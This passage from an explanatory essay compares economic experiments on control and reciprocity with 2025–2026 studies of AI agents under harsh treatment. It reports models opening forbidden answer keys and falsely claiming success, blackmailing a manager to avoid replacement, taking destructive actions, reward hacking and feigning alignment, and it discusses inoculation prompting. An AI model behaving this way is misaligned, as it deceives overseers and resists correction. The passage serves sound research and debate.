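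Researchers can reduce the problem by using payoffs that no published study contains. Malenfant's break-even point moves with the fee, and no earlier experiment lists the right answer for each of the nine fees, so Sol's and Nemotron's choices are a response to the stated payoffs. Researchers can also change the setup so that the published result is wrong. A model that gives about 23 points to a principal who trusts it, whether it starts with 120 points or 300, is probably reciting the published result.

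Trust games are the closest thing to gift exchange that researchers have tried with several models. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard send and return money. Without special instructions, the models showed trust and returned some of what they received. Telling a model to be selfish or unselfish changed its choices more than switching models or versions of the game did. ChatGPT-4 was more generous than people when given a neutral or unselfish role, and all three models were less generous than people when given a selfish one.

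An employer cannot make a grasping clerk generous by adding a sentence to the instructions. If one sentence can do this to a model, its generosity is largely a response to the principal's request rather than to good treatment. The model's training also matters. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to incentives in economic games, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, came closer to maximizing its payoff.

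All these choices are hypothetical. In people, the hidden costs of control looked larger when no money was at stake than when it was, and there is no paid version of the experiments with models to compare.

### The two games that are missing

No study seems to have tested language models in either Falk and Kosfeld's enforced-minimum game or Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl's wage-and-effort market. Both would be easy to run. In the first, a model could make its free choice and its controlled choice in separate conversations, with no memory of the other. This would hide the contrast between the two choices, which Falk and Kosfeld's agents almost certainly noticed because they entered both numbers at once.

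It would prove little if a model gave 23 points when free and 17 when controlled, because the experiment is famous and the model might be repeating the published result. Varying the minimum would be a better test. Summaries usually report that control backfires, but few mention that the loss disappeared at a minimum of 20. A model that gave much less under every minimum would therefore seem to be relying on the well-known finding. New payoffs and an unfamiliar story would also help.

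Even a clear result would concern only numbers that the model can choose without doing any work. A more informative experiment would copy the design of Herz and Zihlmann's photograph experiment. AI agents would do a long task in which a program checks one part and nobody checks the rest. A random half of them would be told of a new minimum for the checked part, with the same token budget as before. If their unchecked work got worse, the experimenters would still have to rule out that the new rule had drawn the model's output toward the part it mentions. Giving a third group an equally long but neutral sentence about the same part would help separate that effect from a reaction to being controlled.

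## Harsh treatment of AI agents, and what training preserves

Tips, threats and insults in a single prompt mostly don't change how well a language model answers. But an AI agent can spend hours on one job, and a manager can reject its work many times along the way. Several teams tested such treatment in 2026 and found that it changed the attitudes agents stated and led at least one model to break more rules. Nobody has yet cleanly measured whether it makes agents withhold effort.

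### The overwork experiment

In early 2026, the political economist Andrew Hall and the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen gave language models a dull office job and varied four of its conditions. They describe the experiment in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, a post from Hall's research lab, Free Systems. They ran 3,680 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In each session, the model played "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarize a technical document according to a strict rubric.

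| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | The manager accepted the summary quickly and gave specific feedback, or rejected adequate summaries for five or six rounds without saying what was wrong |
| Pay | Equal credits for all four workers, or unequal credits that depended on performance, on a coin flip, or on one worker being a human-operated system |
| Manager's tone | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
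| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

These conditions can combine in 32 ways, with an average of about 115 sessions per combination. The models learned about the pay only after they had finished the task. Each then answered survey questions, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), about the legitimacy of the system, inequality, redistribution, unions, merit and what companies owe AI.

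The repeated rejections had the clearest effect, while pay and the manager's tone made little difference. Models that faced repeated rejections were more likely to question the system's legitimacy, and the statement "Society needs radical restructuring" gained the most agreement. On average, attitudes moved by 2 to 5 percent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. Sonnet also expressed more support for redistribution and unions, and agreed more strongly that AI companies should treat their models fairly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini did not change on these questions.

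For Sonnet, Hall, Imas and Nguyen report a standardized effect of about 0.6, which researchers usually consider medium to large. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary:

standardized effect = difference in averages / standard deviation

If Sonnet's average moved by 0.3 points, a standardized effect of 0.6 means the standard deviation was only 0.5. Such low variation is unsurprising, since the same model gave all the answers. Among people whose answers had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same shift would be an effect of 0.2, which counts as small.

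The researchers ran the experiment three times with Sonnet and once with each of the other models. If the five runs were the same size, Sonnet accounted for 2,208 sessions and each of the others for 736. Weak effects are easier to detect in a larger sample, which may partly explain why more of Sonnet's attitudes seemed to change.

### Attitudes or role-play

The survey answers are a poor guide to behavior because nothing depended on them. The same is true of the choices of students who played the enforced-minimum game for worthless points. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on language models' preferences, most of which asks models to state preferences that have no consequences. The study instead measured the choices of 20 models and found that they had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks.

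Hall, Imas and Nguyen suggest that the models were playing a role, and do not claim that they really held the views they expressed. Models learn from human writing, which includes many complaints about bad jobs, and a conversation full of pointless rejections resembles the situations in which people write such complaints. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) reports Hall's hypothesis that the rejections push a model into the persona of someone in a very unpleasant workplace.

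A reader of Imas's newsletter, commenting on *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, goes further, arguing that people's class consciousness rests on material interests and economic dependence, and that a language model has neither. The reader says the model is completing a familiar pattern, the frustrated worker under a bad manager. On this view, the researchers are wrong to call the change "preference drift", because the model had no settled preference to begin with.

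Some of the models' writing also showed awareness that they were in a test. A model that recognizes an experiment about bad working conditions may write what seems to be expected. According to Hagemann, Falk and Kosfeld's participants may have responded to perceived expectations in a similar way.

Hall and his coauthors found that tone and pay hardly affected the models' attitudes, but their experiment did not rule out an effect of treatment in general. They conclude that the nature of the work changed attitudes and the manager's treatment did not. But the models in both groups summarized documents according to a rubric, and the groups differed in how the manager responded. Rejecting adequate work six times without a reason is a form of treatment, one that psychologists would call procedurally unfair however politely the manager phrased it.

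The models that faced rejection also had much longer conversations than the others, so length alone could explain some of the change. To rule this out, the researchers would need a third group whose manager asked for just as many revisions and explained each one.

### Rule-breaking and poor work

The overwork experiment did not measure effort. Hall said in a June interview that his lab still wanted to find out whether such attitudes affect an AI agent's work (Gilson 2026, *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*). By then he was running follow-ups in more isolated software environments. No published study seems to have tested whether overworked AI agents shirk, or repeated the experiment with newer models. Other researchers have studied what AI agents do after harsh treatment, but with different tasks.

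The closest match is *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemma 3 27B, a freely available Google model. In 72 scenarios, the model received up to seven rejections or the same number of neutral replies. It could then misbehave by falsely claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false claim or quitting. It misbehaved in 65 percent of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49 percent after seven neutral replies.

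Almost all of the increase came from the model opening the answer key, which it did 38 percentage points more often. Quitting, the listed behavior closest to shirking, can have contributed little. The model also did no worse afterwards on a separate task, correcting errors in arithmetic. This looks more like cheating under pressure than like the behavior of the Zurich agents, who simply gave less.

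The model may have opened the key without anything like resentment, because the rejections gave it reason to think it couldn't solve the problem honestly. A student who is told seven times that his answer is wrong has reason to think the same. Neutral replies give no such evidence. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* had the same difficulty, because its treatment combined criticism with failure.

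Researchers can get around this by changing a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with the concepts of particular emotions. During an impossible programming task, the pattern for "desperate" grew stronger after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and weakened once the cheat had passed the tests. The researchers then strengthened the pattern artificially, a technique called steering, without changing the task. Jhaveri and colleagues report that cheating rose from 5 to 70 percent. In a test where an early version of the model could blackmail a manager to avoid being replaced, steering raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 percent.

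Steering changed neither the task nor what the model knew about it, so information cannot explain these increases. However, the steering pushed the model harder than any manager's remarks would. When Jhaveri and colleagues steered Gemma toward desperation, misbehavior fell slightly, about as much as when they steered it in a random direction. They consider this weak evidence because they steered the model only slightly.

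Some models express much more frustration than others when they are repeatedly told they are wrong. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models puzzles and questions and kept telling them that their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. After seven rejections, more than 70 percent of Gemma's conversations reached at least 5, which the researchers class as strong negative emotion. Gemini models also showed distress. For the other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, less than 1 percent of conversations reached that level.

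Yet Sonnet's political attitudes moved the most in the overwork experiment. A model can evidently react to rejection on one measure and hardly at all on another, so a calm reply is not good evidence that harsh treatment had no effect. In Anthropic's steering experiments, the model's reasoning also sometimes sounded calm while it cheated.

In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) also measured the quality of work. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 210 office tasks under 16 combinations of supervisor, colleagues and stored memories. Other models judged whether each AI agent had leaked information, taken destructive actions or done deficient work. Deficient work was 34.7 percentage points more common with a hostile supervisor than with a supportive one, and it increased in all six models.

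This is weaker evidence that bad treatment leads to bad work than it looks, because the hostile supervisors also asked for bad work. They demanded that the AI agent act before checking, skip approvals and disclose restricted material, while the supportive ones reminded it to follow procedures. An AI agent that did what it was told would produce the same result as one that retaliated. The largest increases, of about 46 points, were in leaks and destructive actions, which the hostile supervisors requested directly. Separating treatment from instructions would require a supervisor who insults the AI agent while asking for careful work.

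### Notes between sessions

A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, normally stay fixed while people use it. A rejection affects the next answer only because it is still part of the text that the model receives, and the model no longer receives that text once the session ends. The effect can fade sooner. In Gemma, the frustration in the replies fell to near zero after a single neutral message, although its answers to a mood questionnaire remained more negative. Anthropic found that the emotion patterns mostly reflect the current passage and do not track a lasting mood.

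Many AI agents, however, record what they learned about a job in files for later sessions. Hall, Imas and Nguyen tested whether such files could also pass on attitudes in 320 further sessions. They asked models to write a short note to a future instance of themselves in a different setting, covering the most important things they had noticed, learned or realized. New AI agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the job.

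The notes that AI agents left for their successors rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. One note, written by Gemini, included the line "remember the feeling of having no voice". On average, agents that read notes from overworked predecessors questioned the system more, even though their own manager accepted their work quickly. The researchers call this result preliminary.

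The second group of AI agents had only read about bad treatment. If reading about overwork changes the survey answers in the same direction as overwork itself, the agents could be playing a role that the text suggests in both cases. The request for a note may also have shaped what the models wrote, since models asked for a file about how to format summaries would have had less reason to mention how the manager behaved. In the same note, Gemini advised the reader to "simply execute the task as given", which is not a call to work less.

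Workerville also included stored memories. Deficient work was 33.4 points more common with hostile memories than with ones that encouraged caution. But some of the hostile memories recorded earlier shortcuts as normal practice, so the AI agents could have been copying them. In another comparison, Luo and colleagues also gave AI agents with hostile memories a supportive supervisor and protective colleagues. Deficient work rose by a further 16.2 points, with increases in all six models. It should have fallen if good treatment made up for bad memories. Luo and colleagues don't know why it didn't, and take the result as a sign that the models don't work by human mechanisms.

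The principal of an AI agent can read its notes and remove anything he doesn't like. Employers have no such control over what employees remember about a bad year or say to each other about it. New Jersey police, for example, may have stayed resentful about a lost pay dispute because they kept talking about it. The Free Systems researchers warn that few principals are likely to check the files AI agents write for each other, and that heavy filtering could also remove the useful parts.

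The effects of treatment could also last if a company trained a new model on records of past sessions. Training changes the weights, so its effects remain in every later session.

### How training differs from a wage

In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores a model's answers, and the training procedure uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. People often call the scores rewards, which makes them sound like pay.

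A model with only two possible answers, one careful and one careless, shows what the procedure does. Let p be the probability of the careful answer, and let it depend on a single adjustable number z:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where e is the mathematical constant. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the average change in z after each answer is

change in z = h × p × (1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ is the score for a careful answer, R₀ the score for a careless one, and h the size of the adjustments. Suppose h is 1, a careful answer scores 1 and a careless one 0, and the model starts out careful 20 percent of the time. After one average adjustment, it is careful 23 percent of the time, and after ten, 69 percent. (Real adjustments are much smaller and affect billions of numbers at once.)

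Unlike training, a wage persuades a clerk to make an effort without changing her dislike of the work, so she stops working if the employer stops paying. The model in the example doesn't have to know about the scores, and nobody offers it anything. When the scoring ends, it remains careful 69 percent of the time until someone trains it again. Deci's participants, by contrast, spent less time on the puzzles once the payments stopped.

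The contrast is not perfect. A job can change people over the years, so that careful work becomes a habit. And some models can work out from a task how someone will score it, and may choose their answer accordingly. But the formula doesn't depend on such reasoning. It also shows that if p is zero, the change is zero, because this kind of training can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives.

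Scores have the same weakness as the audits in Nagin and colleagues' call centers. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds with probability s, and a cheating attempt escapes detection with probability 1 − q. Both kinds of success earn the same score, so training makes cheating more common when

1 − q > s

Suppose honest attempts succeed 60 percent of the time. If checks catch 30 percent of cheats, cheating gets a higher average reward (0.7 against 0.6), so training makes it more common. If checks catch half, honest work gets the higher reward. Many of the callers stayed honest even when cheating paid, perhaps because they liked their employer. The training procedure, however, reinforces whatever gets more reward. Only the model's existing tendencies could slow the spread of cheating, if they made cheating attempts rare.

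### Permission to cheat

Training can also teach more than the act it rewards. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned reward hacking, or cheating on the scoring, went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. According to Jhaveri and colleagues' summary, the models sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' goals. MacDiarmid's team proposed that the models had learned from human writing to associate cheating with being an untrustworthy AI, so rewarding the cheating also strengthened that character's other traits.

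Their remedy was inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but they no longer developed the other misbehavior. Training rewarded the same act as before and changed only how the prompt described it, so a model that cheated was no longer acting like an untrustworthy AI.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives a related account of why the method works. An instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior makes the model show more of it from the start, so training has less left to change. Suppose, for illustration, that training will bring a model to cheat in 90 percent of its answers. If the model initially cheats 2 percent of the time without permission and 50 percent with it, training has to add 88 points without permission but only 40 with it. The smaller change puts less pressure on the model to cheat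 regardless of the prompt, so it may instead learn to cheat only when the prompt allows it.

The method has several weak points:

- The experiments in *Inoculation Prompting* used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so the evidence for that kind of training rests on fewer studies.
- Inoculating against one habit sometimes affected another. When a model was learning both to write in Spanish and to write in capital letters, inoculating against Spanish also changed how much it learned about capitals, for reasons nobody could identify.
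- In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted behavior at all, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. Earlier work had found that instructions work better the more strongly they bring out the behavior.

The result resembles Falk and Kosfeld's finding that agents gave more when a minimum came from outside than when the principal imposed the same minimum. In both cases, the incentive stayed the same, but its meaning and the resulting behavior changed.

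The resemblance is limited. The Zurich agents drew a conclusion about the principal and reacted within minutes, whereas in the training studies the description changed what the model became, and the effect appeared later, in other tasks. The outside minimum took responsibility away from the principal, while in inoculation prompting the trainers give permission. Schnedler and Vadovic's game is a closer match because only the description differed. Agents in that game minded control less when it protected the principal's own points. The Haifa fine also seems to have worked as permission, but it made parents late more often, whereas the models learned to cheat with or without permission, and permission only kept the cheating from spreading to other behavior.

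### Would better treatment make AI agents safer?

Jhaveri and colleagues argue that it could. They use the term "functional welfare" for behavior that resembles signs of doing well or badly in people and animals, and that varies with how well the model represents itself as doing on its goals. They leave open whether the model feels anything. In their view, these states help predict when a model with acceptable goals will act badly, so developers should monitor them and test models that have a history of failure. Most safety tests miss this because they start with a fresh session. They don't recommend making models as happy as possible, because they expect states at the high end to lead to flattery and too much compliance.

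Based on the steering experiments, Anthropic's researchers suggest teaching models not to associate failed tests with desperation, and choosing training texts that show people staying calm under pressure. Hall, Imas and Nguyen similarly think AI agents will probably need the same management practices that keep human workers satisfied.

With an AI agent, however, the principal can often change how the agent reacts to harsh treatment instead of changing the treatment. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to prefer the calm reply in 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to puzzles. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 to 0.3 percent, with no loss in tests of mathematics and reasoning. An employer could not do this with a resentful clerk. If a few hundred examples can remove the reaction, a developer might see little reason to make managers treat agents better.

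Retraining also has drawbacks, as Jhaveri and colleagues found when they trained Gemma in five ways. They gave the original and retrained models identical conversations that ended in seven rejections. The original then misbehaved in 65 percent of cases. The table shows how the retrained models compared with the original, in percentage points.

| Training | Misbehavior | Repairing errors in arithmetic |
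|---|---|---|
| Solutions in a calm tone, plus practice in finding errors | −18.5 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Solutions in a neutral tone, plus practice in finding errors | −16.3 | About the same |
| Solutions in a calm tone, no such practice | −11.7 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| A joyful personality | −29.2 | −5.2 |
| Documents that present failure in a better light | −39.1 | −22.7 |

The two methods that reduced misbehavior most also did the most damage to the model's ability to correct mistakes, possibly because a model that takes failure too lightly stops looking for errors. The other three lowered misbehavior about as much after neutral replies as after rejections, so they improved the model's behavior in general without making it more resistant to harsh treatment. These results come from one model, and four of the five methods train on arithmetic or personality, not on treatment. Good treatment might avoid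 the trade-off, but nobody has compared it with these training methods.

Training could also hide a reaction instead of removing it. Anthropic and Soligo's team both warn that a model trained to sound calm might keep the internal patterns that drive bad behavior, which would make that behavior harder to predict. In Gemma, the internal signs of negative emotion fell along with the frustrated language, so the retraining seems to have changed more than the wording. But when Soligo and colleagues had the retrained model continue a reply that was already very distressed, 38 percent of the continuations were still highly frustrated, so the retraining did not reliably teach it to recover.

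Luo and colleagues doubt that human ideas about fair treatment apply to AI agents, which they say do not experience injustice or retaliate as people do. They argue that agents' behavior results from the instructions, messages and memories in front of them. If so, a supportive manager helps only as far as his words steer the agent toward good work, and clear instructions might do as well. Xiao and colleagues object to the measurements. Developers shape both the model and the signs used to judge its welfare, so they can produce or remove those signs at will through ordinary training. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that a state is worth naming only if it predicts behavior in settings other than the one that produced it, a standard their own tests met only in part.

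The disagreement matters little for some decisions. A manager who explains why a summary fails the rubric will probably get a better summary, whether or not the AI agent has anything like goodwill. The disagreement matters more when fairness and safety conflict. Long, Sebo and Sims, and separately Bradley and Saad, point out that practices that improve safety might be wrong if models have interests. Many safety tests, for example, deceive a model about its situation to see how it acts when it believes the situation is real. A developer who gave up such tests to treat models honestly would lose one of the main ways to find out how they behave.
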